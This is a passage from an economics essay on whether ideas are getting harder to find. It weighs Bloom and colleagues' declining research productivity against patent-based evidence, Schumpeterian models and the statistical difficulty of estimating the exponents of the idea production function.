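Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, raise a different objection, which is that the method divides each period's growth by the number of researchers working in that same period. But research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and then goes out of date. Based on agricultural data, they doubt that a decline in researchers' productivity explains the slowdown in productivity growth.

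A fixed delay would not change β much. If effort grows by 4.3 per cent a year and takes 20 years to produce results, the effort behind current productivity growth is always 42 per cent of current effort, and research productivity falls at the same rate as before. Delays matter when the growth rate of effort changes. An essay from the OECD lists stagnant research spending through much of the late twentieth century as a possible cause of slower technological progress in American agriculture. Stagnant spending is hard to reconcile with the 23-fold rise in corn seed research but more consistent with broader measures of farm research, which grew much less.

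Knowledge going out of date is a bigger problem for interpreting β. If pests adapt to a resistant variety, plant breeders need more research just to maintain yields. The simple idea production function has no term for this, so a growing need to replace outdated knowledge looks the same as ideas getting harder to find.

### Productivity growth as a measure of ideas

New ideas raise productivity only if people use them. A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers never buy, perhaps because they have not heard of them or think they are risky. Yields would stagnate, and the researchers would appear unproductive under Bloom and colleagues' method.

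Asterisk argues that this has happened across the American economy because more productive firms have stopped winning customers from less productive ones. Suppose two firms have productivity levels of 100 and 200 and half the market each, for an average of 150. If both improve by 10 per cent, the average also rises by 10 per cent, to 165. But if the more productive firm's market share falls to 40 per cent at the same time, the average rises by less than 3 per cent, to 154. According to research that Asterisk cites, productivity within the average American firm has grown about as fast as before, while less productive firms have gained market share.

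This could explain much of the slowdown in TFP growth, but the slowdown accounts for less than a factor of 2 in the 41-fold decline in research productivity. The rest comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, which would have made growth much faster if research productivity had stayed constant. Even if ideas could have raised TFP by 2 per cent a year throughout, and poorly functioning markets had caused the shortfall, β would still be 4.3/2, or about 2.2. Markets could explain the whole decline only if they had become more than twenty times worse at turning ideas into growth.

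Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly challenged the explanation of the aggregate trend, not the trend itself. In *The rising returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data from 1976 to 2018 and found that research by American manufacturers has become much more effective at raising the output of the firm that pays for it. They reconcile this with weak productivity growth by arguing that rivals' research has become more effective too, so each firm's innovations lose their value sooner. For example, if new research adds 20 per cent a year to a firm's stock of useful knowledge and 15 per cent goes out of date, the stock grows by 5 per cent. If obsolescence rises to 18 per cent, the same research produces growth of 2 per cent.

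On this account, a high aggregate β partly reflects competition between firms. How much is unclear, because an invention that makes a rival's product obsolete hurts the rival but can still benefit everyone else. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes a related finding that firms now obtain more patents per unit of research. Neither result removes the gap between rising research effort and flat aggregate growth, but both raise doubts about whether β measures a property of ideas or of the economy that uses them.

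### Spreading research over more products

The main theoretical alternative accepts the aggregate figures but denies that research has become less productive. In what economists call Schumpeterian growth models, a larger economy makes more kinds of product, and researchers spread out over them. The growth rate of each product depends on the number of researchers working on it:

growth of each product = θ × (researchers / number of products)

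If an economy goes from 100 researchers and 10 products to 1,000 researchers and 100 products, each product still has 10 researchers and improves as fast as before. Total research effort has risen tenfold without raising growth, even though ideas have not become harder to find. In such an economy, a larger population has no lasting effect on the growth rate, but devoting a larger share of the economy to research does.

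Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt defended Schumpeterian growth theory in 2007. For steady growth, the theory requires only that research keep its share of the economy, not that research effort grow at any particular rate. Growth in American research effort had slowed for decades without a matching fall in TFP growth, and Ha and Howitt took this as evidence for the theory.

The same pattern appears in the figures from Bloom and colleagues. Effort grew by about 2.7 per cent a year between the 1980s and the 2000s, well below the long-run average, but TFP growth was about the same in both decades. With a return of 0.32, effort growth of 2.7 per cent can support TFP growth of only about 0.9 per cent in the long run. A defender of semi-endogenous growth can reply that TFP growth adjusts slowly. Half of any gap between current and long-run growth remains after 26 years at that rate of effort growth,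 so two decades are too short to settle the question.

Bloom and colleagues studied individual products because they provide more useful evidence here. Research effort on corn rose by a factor of between 5 and 23, while yields grew no faster. If new products had absorbed all the extra researchers, effort on an existing product like corn would have stayed about constant. Effort on chips also rose without faster improvement, and in most individual firms effort rose while growth fell. Products are not perfectly well defined, since a chip in 2014 had to meet requirements that one in 1971 did not, such as low power use in phones. But research productivity still fell eightfold if we count only the research most closely related to Moore's law.

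Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative could still hold if research productivity is falling for existing products but constant for the invention of new ones, and the number of people inventing new ones has not grown. They know of no growth model in which that number stays flat while the population grows. If inventing new products were that much more rewarding, more researchers should have moved into it.

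## What patent records show

Weak productivity growth can result from a failure to use ideas as well as a shortage of them. Patents are a more direct count of ideas, and US records of them begin before 1850.

### What a patent count measures

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time. The number of patents granted in a year therefore measures how many inventions somebody thought worth protecting and a patent office accepted. It leaves out inventions that firms keep secret. It can also change when the law, the office's workload or firms' habits change, even if people invent as much as before.

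Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, concluded that US patent grants fell in the 1970s because the Patent Office was short of money. Kortum and Lerner (1997), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, attributed a later surge in patenting to changes in how firms managed research, which led to more innovation. They found little support in domestic and international patent data for the conventional view that the surge came from a specialised appeals court Congress set up in 1982.

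Patents also differ greatly in value. In the European estimates that Griliches reviews, between 5 and 10 per cent of patents account for half of the total value. If v is the standard deviation of patent values divided by their mean, the number of patents a firm obtains explains only 1/(1 + v²) of the variation in the total value of its new patents. At the highest estimate of v, 3.6, that share is about 7 per cent.

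The average value of a patent can also change over time. Between 1965 and 1975, patents per scientist fell sharply in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. But the estimated value of patent rights per scientist and engineer stayed about the same in Germany and the United Kingdom, and fell only slightly in France.

### The fall in patents per researcher

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, compared American patents with the number of scientists and engineers doing industrial research. He counted only inventions whose owners first sought protection in the United States, because most of the others came from research done abroad.

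| | 1957 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial researchers | 229,400 | 720,200 |
| Successful patent applications | 39,200 | 58,500 |
| Patents per 100 researchers | 17 | 8 |

Patents per researcher fell in many other countries. In the United States, patents per unit of real research spending fell in every manufacturing industry with data, so the decline did not come only from a shift towards industries that patent little.

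Kortum considers three explanations for the long decline. Patentable inventions may have become harder to find, they may have become more valuable and so worth more effort, or firms may have patented a smaller fraction of them. In earlier work he had concluded that the third must be part of the explanation, but surveys of research managers did not support it. His 1994 model combines the first two. Griliches disagreed and attributed the decline to changes in what a patent represents, not to diminishing returns.

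In Kortum's model, researchers draw ideas at random from a fixed distribution of quality, and an idea earns a patent only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product. The nth idea therefore has a 1 in n chance of earning a patent. If R is current research effort and S is all the research done to date, new patents arrive at a rate proportional to R/S. When research effort grows at a steady rate, S eventually grows at the same rate, so the number of patents per year levels off while the number per researcher falls.

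For productivity to grow steadily as well, each patent must on average improve on the previous best by the same percentage. This requires a particular distribution of idea quality, the Pareto distribution, in which exceptionally good ideas are rare but have no upper limit. Technology is then proportional to S^r, and its growth rate is

Ȧ/A = r·R/S ∝ R·A^(−1/r)

This is the idea production function with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 1/r. The number of researchers grew by 3.6 per cent a year, while TFP grew by 1.3 per cent a year in private business and 2.0 per cent in manufacturing, so r is 0.36 for private business and 0.55 for manufacturing. The private business figure is close to Bloom and colleagues' return but does not independently confirm it, because both come from dividing productivity growth by the growth of research effort. The patent counts support the explanation but do not affect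 the value of r.

Kortum doubted that r was as high as 0.36, because his model then predicts that the economy should devote at least four times as large a share of its human resources to research as it did. An r of 0.05 to 0.1 fits the actual share and agrees with the statistical studies he cites, but research would then explain less than half a percentage point of annual productivity growth. Alternatively, imitation may deprive inventors of rewards that they receive in the model, in which case research could be more productive than its share of resources suggests.

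### Finding breakthroughs in the text

A simple count of patents gives the telephone the same weight as a new cover for a petroleum lamp. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) try to separate important patents from minor ones by comparing the words in more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. Citations are the usual guide to importance, but the patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947, and Bell's 1876 telephone patent had only ten by 2018.

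Kelly and colleagues first weight each word in a patent more heavily if the patent uses it often and less heavily if many earlier patents used it. They ignore later patents at this stage. For example, Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to contain the phrase "alternating current", which later appeared in tens of thousands of patents. A standard method would count those later patents and treat Tesla's phrase as common.

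They then give each pair of patents a similarity score from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. Adding up these scores gives the importance of a patent:

importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years / similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

Tesla's patent has a high importance score because it resembles later patents much more than earlier ones. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system scores lower because it resembles many earlier patents as well as many later ones. The average score of all patents issued in the same year is then subtracted from each patent's score, and the top 10 per cent of the results are called breakthroughs.

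As a check, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 historically famous patents. On average, these rank above 78 per cent of all patents by text and above 75 per cent by citations, once both measures are adjusted for the year of issue. The text method does only slightly better here, though it needs only ten years of later patents, whereas the citations span the whole record. It also badly misranks some patents, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

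Breakthrough patents per head came in three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone, electric lighting and better railways. The second, from 1920 to 1935, was strongest in plastics and chemicals. The third, from 1985 onwards, was strongest in computing, genetics and telecommunications. Ordinary patents per head, by contrast, stayed flat from 1870 to 1930, dipped until 1980 and then rose sharply.

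When the index of breakthroughs per person was one standard deviation higher, annual productivity growth over the next ten years was 0.5 to 2 per cent higher. Industries with more breakthroughs also had faster productivity growth over the following five years. These are correlations, and the index does not give a return to research because it doesn't measure breakthroughs per researcher. The third wave is also a puzzle, since American TFP grew more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1930s.

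### Ideas per research dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that American firms now obtain more patents per unit of research. They matched patents to confidential census records covering nearly all private American employers from 1977 to 2021, which let them study separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

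Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–2016. The rise would be larger if research spending were divided by wages instead. Patents per dollar fell among publicly traded firms, which helps explain why earlier studies found a decline. Patenting had shifted away from the firms those studies covered. For example, manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70 per cent in the 1970s to 30 per cent in the 2010s.

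Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents change when its own research spending changes. The elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48 over the period, so a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 per cent more patents at the start and 39 per cent more at the end. This is not an estimate of λ, which describes the effect of more research across the whole economy. It does not measure β either, because if ideas become harder for every firm to find, the regression attributes the resulting decline in patents to the period and not to the firm's spending.

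The period effects are therefore the more relevant test. They show how many patents firms obtained in each five-year period after accounting for their research. The effects fell significantly in only two of the 18 versions of the regression, which use different measures of research and patents. One of those two was the most straightforward version, which compares patent grants with research spending. The period effects also include changes in patent law and in firms' willingness to patent, so easier patenting could hide a real decline.

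Exponential growth can get harder even when patents per research dollar are rising. If each patent adds the same absolute amount to technology and λ is 1, a constant number of patents per unit of research means that φ is 0 and β is 1. Under those assumptions, the rising ratio that Fort and colleagues found would put β below 1, well under the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated, but β could still be above zero.

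If each patent is instead a fixed percentage improvement, as in Kortum's model, productivity growth should have risen in proportion to the number of patents firms obtained each year. That number roughly quadrupled, because research spending rose by a factor of 2.9 and patents per dollar by a factor of 1.5. Productivity growth did not quadruple, so either the average patent has become a smaller percentage improvement or the economy has become worse at using patented ideas.

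### Growth per idea

To see whether firms still benefit from their ideas, Fort and colleagues compared growth in each firm's sales per worker with growth in its total stock of patents over five-year periods. In 1977–1982, when a firm's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker tended to grow 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, that 1.2-point difference had risen to 3.7 points.

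They then used a similar regression to split the total sales growth of patenting firms into parts. The table shows percentage growth over each five-year period.

| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted from patents | Predicted from employment | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
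| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

From 1977 to 2017, patents predict about 27 per cent of these firms' sales growth. Their contribution did not collapse after 2002, but the contribution of other factors turned negative. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at stopping rivals from using their ideas. The data may also miss some of the gains because they include only sales by firms' American establishments.

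If the problem is in turning ideas into output, Bloom and colleagues' return of 1/3 understates how much research could achieve in an economy that used ideas well. More researchers would still produce more ideas, but much of the benefit would depend on whether those ideas reached other firms. Asterisk therefore argues that people who want faster growth should focus more on competition and less on reforming science.

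But the same results also contain evidence of declining research productivity. The growth predicted from patents stayed between 1 and 4 per cent in every five-year period and did not rise steadily, while research spending nearly tripled. So even the part of growth that Fort and colleagues attribute to firms' own ideas did not keep pace with research. They acknowledge that more research raises the number of new patents but does not necessarily make the stock of patents grow faster. Part of this comes from their method, which makes a firm's patent stock grow fastest when it obtains its first patent.

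Their data also start too late to test most of the decline in aggregate research productivity. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, it fell much more between the 1960s and the 1980s than over the following two decades. Kortum's data cover more of that earlier period, and in them patents per researcher did fall.

### Whether patents have become smaller ideas

*Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that patents are a poor measure of innovation because patenting soared without faster productivity growth. It cites research by Anne Marie Knott showing that companies' revenue per dollar of research fell by 65 per cent over thirty years. This alone does not show that the ideas were smaller, because weaker markets could also have reduced the revenue from good ideas. Asterisk reports that an earlier draft by Fort and colleagues found a fall in the stock market value of the average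 patent, which weaker markets could also explain.

Fort and colleagues' main defence is that better patents have also become more common. Citations from other firms per research dollar rose until the last decade of the data, then levelled off. Fort and colleagues count a patent as a breakthrough if it ranks in the top 5 per cent by Kelly and colleagues' method. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply and then fell, but ended above their starting level.

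Neither citation counts nor Kelly and colleagues' measure of importance can rule out that patented ideas have become smaller. When people file more patents, earlier patents can receive more citations without being any better. Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average importance to correct for changes in language and in the number of patents, but this would also remove any decline that affected every patent by the same proportion. They also warn that when a field starts patenting more, as software did, its earlier patents can look influential because many similar ones follow. Information firms, which include software companies, accounted for 37 per cent of breakthroughs in the 2010s.

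Some evidence also suggests that firms trade quantity for quality. Lanjouw and Schankerman (2004), in *Patent Quality and Research Productivity*, found that American manufacturers with fewer patents per unit of research tended to have better ones between 1980 and 1993. Patents per researcher may therefore exaggerate both the earlier fall in research productivity and the later rise.

The stronger link between patents and firm growth is better evidence, but it concerns percentage growth in a firm's patent stock. A 10 per cent increase takes 10 new patents for a firm with 100 and 100 for a firm with 1,000. The effect of a given percentage increase roughly tripled, so if a firm's stock more than tripled, each additional patent still contributed less than before. Each patent is probably a smaller proportional improvement than it used to be, even if inventors are as good as ever at producing patentable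 inventions. The patent data therefore give more reason to doubt the size of β than to doubt that it is positive.

### Patents before 1850

*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) plots US patents over time and finds rapid exponential growth until about 1860, then slower exponential growth. The early figures are hard to interpret because patent law also changed. From 1793 to 1836, the United States granted patents without examining whether the inventions were new.

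Even a perfect count would not determine λ and φ. If each patent adds the same amount to technology, the idea production function gives

growth of patents per year = λ·(growth of research effort) + φ·(growth of technology)

Suppose that patenting grew by 6 per cent a year. If λ is 1, the number of inventors could have grown by 6 per cent a year with φ equal to 0, or by 4 per cent with technology growing by 2 per cent and φ equal to 1. Choosing between these explanations requires separate figures for inventors and technology. Bellina and colleagues do not provide these figures because they model innovation as the recombination of existing elements, without a term for the number of inventors.

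Kelly and colleagues' text data reach back to 1840, but they have the same limitation. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent had no close predecessors in the previous five years and sixteen close successors in the next five. Howe's machine may have made further inventions easier, which would raise φ, or it may have drawn many inventors to the same problem, which would lower λ.

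## Why the exponents are hard to estimate

Estimating λ and β separately requires data on both research effort and technology. Annual US data on both go back to 1948, but the two series have grown so smoothly that researchers can learn little from them beyond the ratio of the exponents, r.

### Different exponents with the same history

Suppose that research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1 per cent, so r is 1/4. If λ is 1 and β is 4, the extra researchers each year raise technology's growth rate by about 4 per cent of its value, and the extra difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by the same amount. If λ is 1/4 and β is 1, both effects are a quarter as large. The effects cancel out in either case, so technology keeps growing by 1 per cent a year. With a suitable θ for each pair of values, both pairs fit the past perfectly.

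Now suppose effort jumps tenfold at the start of a year and then goes back to growing by 4 per cent a year. The table shows technology relative to its level just before the jump.

| | λ = 1, β = 4 | λ = 1/4, β = 1 | No jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate just after the jump | 10% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Technology after 1 year | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Technology after 10 years | 1.56 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Technology after 50 years | 2.84 | 2.15 | 1.65 |

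With both pairs, technology is eventually 78 per cent higher than it would have been without the jump, because 10^(1/4) is 1.78. After ten years, though, the gain is 41 per cent with the first pair and only 7 per cent with the second. Historical data can't distinguish the two pairs because past growth was smooth.

Even a good estimate of λ from ordinary changes in research effort might not apply to an increase as large as AI could bring. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

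### Four estimation methods

Erdil and colleagues survey four methods. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort, which gives r but neither exponent. Between 1948 and 2014, American TFP grew by 1.41 per cent a year and the effective number of researchers by 5.15 per cent, so r is about 0.27. This method needs only two average growth rates, but it can be badly wrong if technology has not yet settled at its long-run growth rate. For a chess engine, its estimate of the return was about three times that of a fuller analysis.

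The second method is linear regression. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation gives

log(Ȧ/A) = log θ + λ·log R − β·log A

and a regression can estimate λ and β as the slopes. But this works only if technology rises in every interval, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. American TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use a regression for it. Longer intervals would remove the negative growth rates, but they would also average away the changes in effort that the regression needs.

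The smoothness of the data also makes it hard to estimate the exponents separately. The logarithms of effort and technology have a correlation of 0.974, so one rarely moved without the other. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces the number of useful observations by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 19 here. The 67 annual figures therefore contain about as much information on the separate exponents as 3 observations would if effort and technology were uncorrelated, and more sophisticated statistical methods can't supply the missing information.

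The third method, maximum likelihood, can handle years in which TFP falls. Erdil and colleagues add random shocks to the idea production function and look for the values of λ and β that make the recorded history most probable. In their version, if conditions double the expected rate of progress, one year brings the average progress and random variation of two ordinary years. The method needs plenty of data and a realistic model of the shocks, and changing that model can change the estimates substantially.

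Erdil and colleagues measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, refitting the model 100 times to see how much the estimates varied. The last column of the table shows each estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.

| | Best fit for US TFP | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 5.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 10.3 |
| λ | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 to 2.9 |
| r | 0.25 | 17.4 | no useful range |
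| r, if λ is above zero | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.14 to 0.36 |

The range for β easily includes Bloom and colleagues' 3.1, but it also includes values so low that ideas would barely be getting harder to find. The standard error for r is very large because r is λ divided by β, and β may be close to zero, so the ratio can take almost any value. In 6 of the 100 refits, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Excluding those 6 refits makes the estimate of r fairly precise.

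But leaving them out assumes that research raises TFP, and these data barely support that. If research effort had no effect, a model that includes it would still fit this much better than the no-effect model about 13 per cent of the time by chance. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the research workforce drove American productivity must have other reasons. There are such reasons, including evidence that firms obtain more patents when they spend more on research. Two smooth upward trends would look much the same whether or not one caused the other, so the weak result reflects the limits of these data more than the effect of research.

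Bayesian inference, the fourth method, starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and uses the data to narrow it. It can work with a single measured growth rate, whereas the other statistical methods need at least three periods to estimate θ, λ and β, and a fourth to estimate the size of the shocks. Erdil and colleagues used it for several kinds of software for which they had little data, but not for TFP. Their initial 90 per cent range for r was 0.03 to 37.5, and one observation narrowed this to ranges whose upper ends were between 3 and 13 times their lower ends.

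Some of that precision comes from the starting assumptions, including an assumed normal rate of progress. If measured progress is much slower than that rate, the method tends to attribute the difference to a low r. One observation is also too few to check whether the idea production function describes the field at all.

### Effort that responds to expected success

All four methods can give the wrong answer if funders put more money into research when they expect it to succeed. Suppose the true λ is 0.5, and a new instrument makes every researcher in a field 20 per cent more productive. Funders notice and double the number of researchers. The extra researchers alone would have raised the flow of ideas by 41 per cent, but with the new instrument it rises by 70 per cent. An economist who attributes the whole increase to the extra researchers would estimate λ at 0.76.

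The bias is in the opposite direction if governments increase research spending because progress has slowed. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an instrument, something that changes research effort and affects progress only through that effort. A lottery that assigned research budgets would be ideal. Erdil and colleagues looked for a usable instrument and didn't find one with enough data.

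### Delays between research and results

A fixed delay distorts an estimate of r only slightly when effort grows steadily. It distorts an estimate of λ much more, because that estimate depends on the occasions when effort speeds up or slows down. Suppose a country doubles its research effort and the results arrive ten years later. A regression that compares effort and growth in the same year will find almost no response to the doubling, and then a rise in growth ten years later without any new increase in effort. Both bias the estimate of λ towards zero.

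Averaging over longer periods reduces this error, but it leaves fewer observations and smooths out the changes in effort. Forecasters also want to know the delay itself, since even a high λ would not produce quick results if new ideas take decades to reach the economy.

### Mismeasured effort and technology

Economists also have to decide whose work counts as research effort. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues point out that the count could include only the few people who work on the best engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs. The choice matters most in new fields, where the narrow group starts small and grows quickly. If technology improves by 10 per cent a year while specialists increase by 20 per cent and the wider profession by 5 per cent, r is 0.5 if only specialists count and 2 if the wider profession does.

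Research spending has a different problem, because a larger budget can push up wages. If spending doubles and wages rise by 25 per cent, the number of researchers rises by only 60 per cent. If the true λ is 1, the flow of ideas also rises by 60 per cent, but an estimate based on spending would give a λ of 0.68. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages to avoid this. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that this correction may still be too small, because people who join a growing research workforce may be less productive than those already in it.

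Errors in measuring technology directly affect estimates of r. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) cites research attributing about half of American TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 to customers moving between firms in ways that made the economy more efficient. If the same were true of the whole period since 1948, ideas would account for only about half of TFP growth, and r would fall from 0.27 to about 0.14. However, Asterisk cites evidence that less productive firms gained market share, and correcting for that would raise r instead.

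### Ideas borrowed from other fields

Researchers also use ideas that other fields paid for. A biologist benefits from faster computers, for instance, but the cost of developing them doesn't appear in the budget for biology. One way to include this is to add a term for the technology of other fields, S:

Ȧ/A = θ·R^λ·S^μ·A^(−β)

where μ (mu) measures how much S helps. When everything grows steadily, the ratio of growth rates is

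g_A/g_R = λ/β + (μ/β)·(g_S/g_R)

The first term on the right is the field's own return, and the second is the contribution from outside technology. Suppose λ is 1, β is 2 and μ is 0.4, with research effort growing by 4 per cent a year and outside technology by 10 per cent. The field's technology then grows by 4 per cent a year, so dividing its growth rate by that of research effort gives an estimated return of 1, twice the true value of 0.5. A government that doubled the field's research based on this estimate would expect the field's technology to double eventually, but it would rise by only 41 per cent.

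If outside technology stopped improving, the field's growth would fall towards 2 per cent a year. Someone looking only at the field's own figures might conclude that its researchers had used up the easy ideas, even though λ and β had not changed.

Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they could not assemble figures for all of that research. Estimates for the whole economy include ideas borrowed between domestic fields but miss ideas from abroad. They also cannot show what would happen if only one field received more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model with separate research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

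### Research capital

Researchers also need laboratories, instruments and computers. If these were in short supply, hiring more researchers would produce fewer extra ideas, and an economist who counted only researchers could mistake the shortage for ideas getting harder to find. Growiec and colleagues tested this with American data from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications as the measure of new ideas. Their idea production function is

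new ideas = [η·(a_K·K)^((ξ−1)/ξ) + (1−η)·(a_L·L)^((ξ−1)/ξ)]^(ξ/(ξ−1))

K is research capital, L is research labour, and a_K and a_L are the productivity of each, all measured relative to their averages. η (eta) is capital's share of research costs, set at one third in most versions. The elasticity of substitution, ξ (xi), measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is estimated at 0.7 to 0.8, so if researchers became 10 per cent more expensive relative to equipment, laboratories would use about 7 to 8 per cent more equipment per researcher.

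An elasticity below 1 means that adding more of one input helps much less without more of the other. If the elasticity ξ is 0.75, ten times as many researchers using the same equipment would produce about 3.8 times as many ideas.

In the versions that fit best, research productivity moves in waves, with no lasting decline. It falls until the 1980s, rises until about 2010, then starts to fall again. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the economy is short of research capital, and that ideas are not simply getting harder to find. Given the growth rates they started from, I doubt that adding capital is what removed the decline.

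| | Average growth, 1968–2019 (% a year) |
|---|---|
| New patent applications | 3.2 |
| Patents in force | 2.4 |
| Research capital | 3.4 |
| Research labour | 2.1 |
| Research spending divided by research wages | 2.5 |

One way to combine several inputs is to weight the growth of each by its share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues do for AI research. With a capital share of one third, research effort grows by 2.5 per cent a year under this method, the same rate as when spending is divided by wages. The match is unsurprising because Bloom and colleagues' measure already includes spending on equipment, although it treats a dollar of equipment as a perfect substitute for a dollar of wages.

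The choice of output makes a much bigger difference. Patent applications per unit of that effort rose by 0.7 per cent a year. Research productivity fell by 1.6 per cent a year if output is measured as applications as a proportion of patents in force, which is closer to a growth rate. Growiec and colleagues used TFP growth as the output and kept capital in the equation, and found that the productivity of research labour fell by 2.5 per cent a year and that of research capital by about 3.5 per cent.

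The evidence of a capital shortage is also indirect. Measured capital grew faster than research labour, and it becomes the scarcer input only after an adjustment for each input's productivity. Growiec and colleagues can't observe those productivities, so they infer them from the same data. Their estimate of the elasticity is more useful because it stays between about 0.5 and 0.8 in the better-fitting versions, whether they measure ideas by patent applications, highly cited patents or TFP. It suggests λ depends on whether equipment grows along with the research workforce.

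### Combining published estimates

Economists have also estimated the exponents by comparing countries, regions and industries, where research effort varies more than it does in one country's history. Two meta-analyses combine the results of many such studies. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, find an average φ slightly below 1, so β is small but positive. In an earlier version of that paper, *The Production of Knowledge* (2017), the confidence interval for the average φ extends above 1, so β could be negative. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, find an average λ of about 0.2.

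Small differences in φ change r a great deal at these values. With λ at 0.2, r is 1 if φ is 0.8, 2 if φ is 0.9 and 4 if φ is 0.95. All three returns are far above the 0.25 to 0.32 estimated from American TFP, even though a λ of 0.2 looks pessimistic on its own. I would not treat any of them as a real estimate of r, because the average λ and the average φ come from separate meta-analyses of studies that measure knowledge in different ways. The average φ is lower in studies that measure existing knowledge by something other than the stock of patents, and in studies that cover only rich countries.

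Sequeira and Neves also find some evidence of publication bias. Journals tend to prefer clear positive results, so published averages are often too high, and the typical λ could be even lower than 0.2. But estimates of λ are higher in studies that use instruments or measure research effort by labour, which suggests that the simpler methods understate it. Comparisons between countries may also understate it, because countries use one another's ideas.

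Uncertainty about λ makes the effect of a sudden increase in research very uncertain. If research effort rose tenfold, the flow of new ideas would at first be 1.6 times as large if λ is 0.2, and 21 times as large if λ is 1.33, the value that best fits American TFP.

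## Whether returns change between economic eras

Economists can estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, even when they cannot separate the two exponents. But their estimates from different periods differ widely, and an estimate from one era is useful for another only if r stays the same.

| Evidence | Period | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer, joint solution | one million BC to 1990 | population | 2 |
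| Roodman, world output | 10,000 BC to 2019 | spending in goods | 1.25 |
| Garfinkel, world population | 10,000 BC to 1700 | population | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Kortum, American private business | 1957 to 1989 | industrial researchers | 0.36 |
| Bloom and colleagues, American economy | 1930s to 2000s | spending divided by wages | 0.32 |
| Roodman, American economy | since 1930 | spending in goods | 0.25 |

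Estimates of the returns to research are much lower for later eras, mostly because the estimates differ in what they count as research.

### Why Kremer's return is six times the modern one

Kremer divided TFP growth of 2 per cent a year by population growth of 1 per cent. The table below replaces his inputs one at a time with those from the 2017 version of the study by Bloom and colleagues.

| Step | Return |
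|---|---|
| Kremer's figures, 2% divided by 1% | 2.0 |
| American TFP growth of 1.5% instead of 2% | 1.5 |
| Research effort growing by 4.3% instead of population growing by 1% | 0.35 |
| Allowing for the slowdown in TFP growth | 0.29 |

The last step is needed because American TFP growth fell while effort rose, so the economy was not in the steady state that simple division assumes. The final version of the study gives 0.32 instead of 0.29. In proportional terms, about three quarters of the gap comes from counting researchers instead of people.

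If the population grew by 1 per cent a year and research effort by 4.3 per cent, research effort per person grew by about 3.3 per cent a year. Missing records from 1930s workshops may account for some of that increase, but it is hard to believe they account for all of it, because true research effort in the 1930s would then have to be about eleven times the recorded amount. If they did account for all of it, population would be the better measure of research effort and the return would be about 1.5.

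So most of the increase was probably real, but the growth it produced is temporary because the share of people doing research cannot rise for ever. Once that share stops rising, research effort grows only as fast as the population. With a return of 0.32 and population growth of 1 per cent, TFP growth eventually falls to about 0.3 per cent a year. On these figures, the rising research share accounted for about 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points of American TFP growth. Kremer's division attributes all 1.5 points to population growth and treats them as permanent.

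Growth of this kind can still last for generations, because it continues while the share rises and fades slowly after the share stops rising. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, TFP growth would then take about 32 years to fall from 1.5 to 0.75 per cent.

The comparison so far is of little use for the distant past, because Kremer's return of 2 comes entirely from modern growth rates. Garfinkel's range for the scale exponent B before 1700 gives a better estimate for the pre-industrial era, but that estimate depends on the exponent on land. The table uses Kremer's Malthusian model with λ set to 1.

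| Exponent on land | r if population growth was exponential (B = 0) | r over Garfinkel's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
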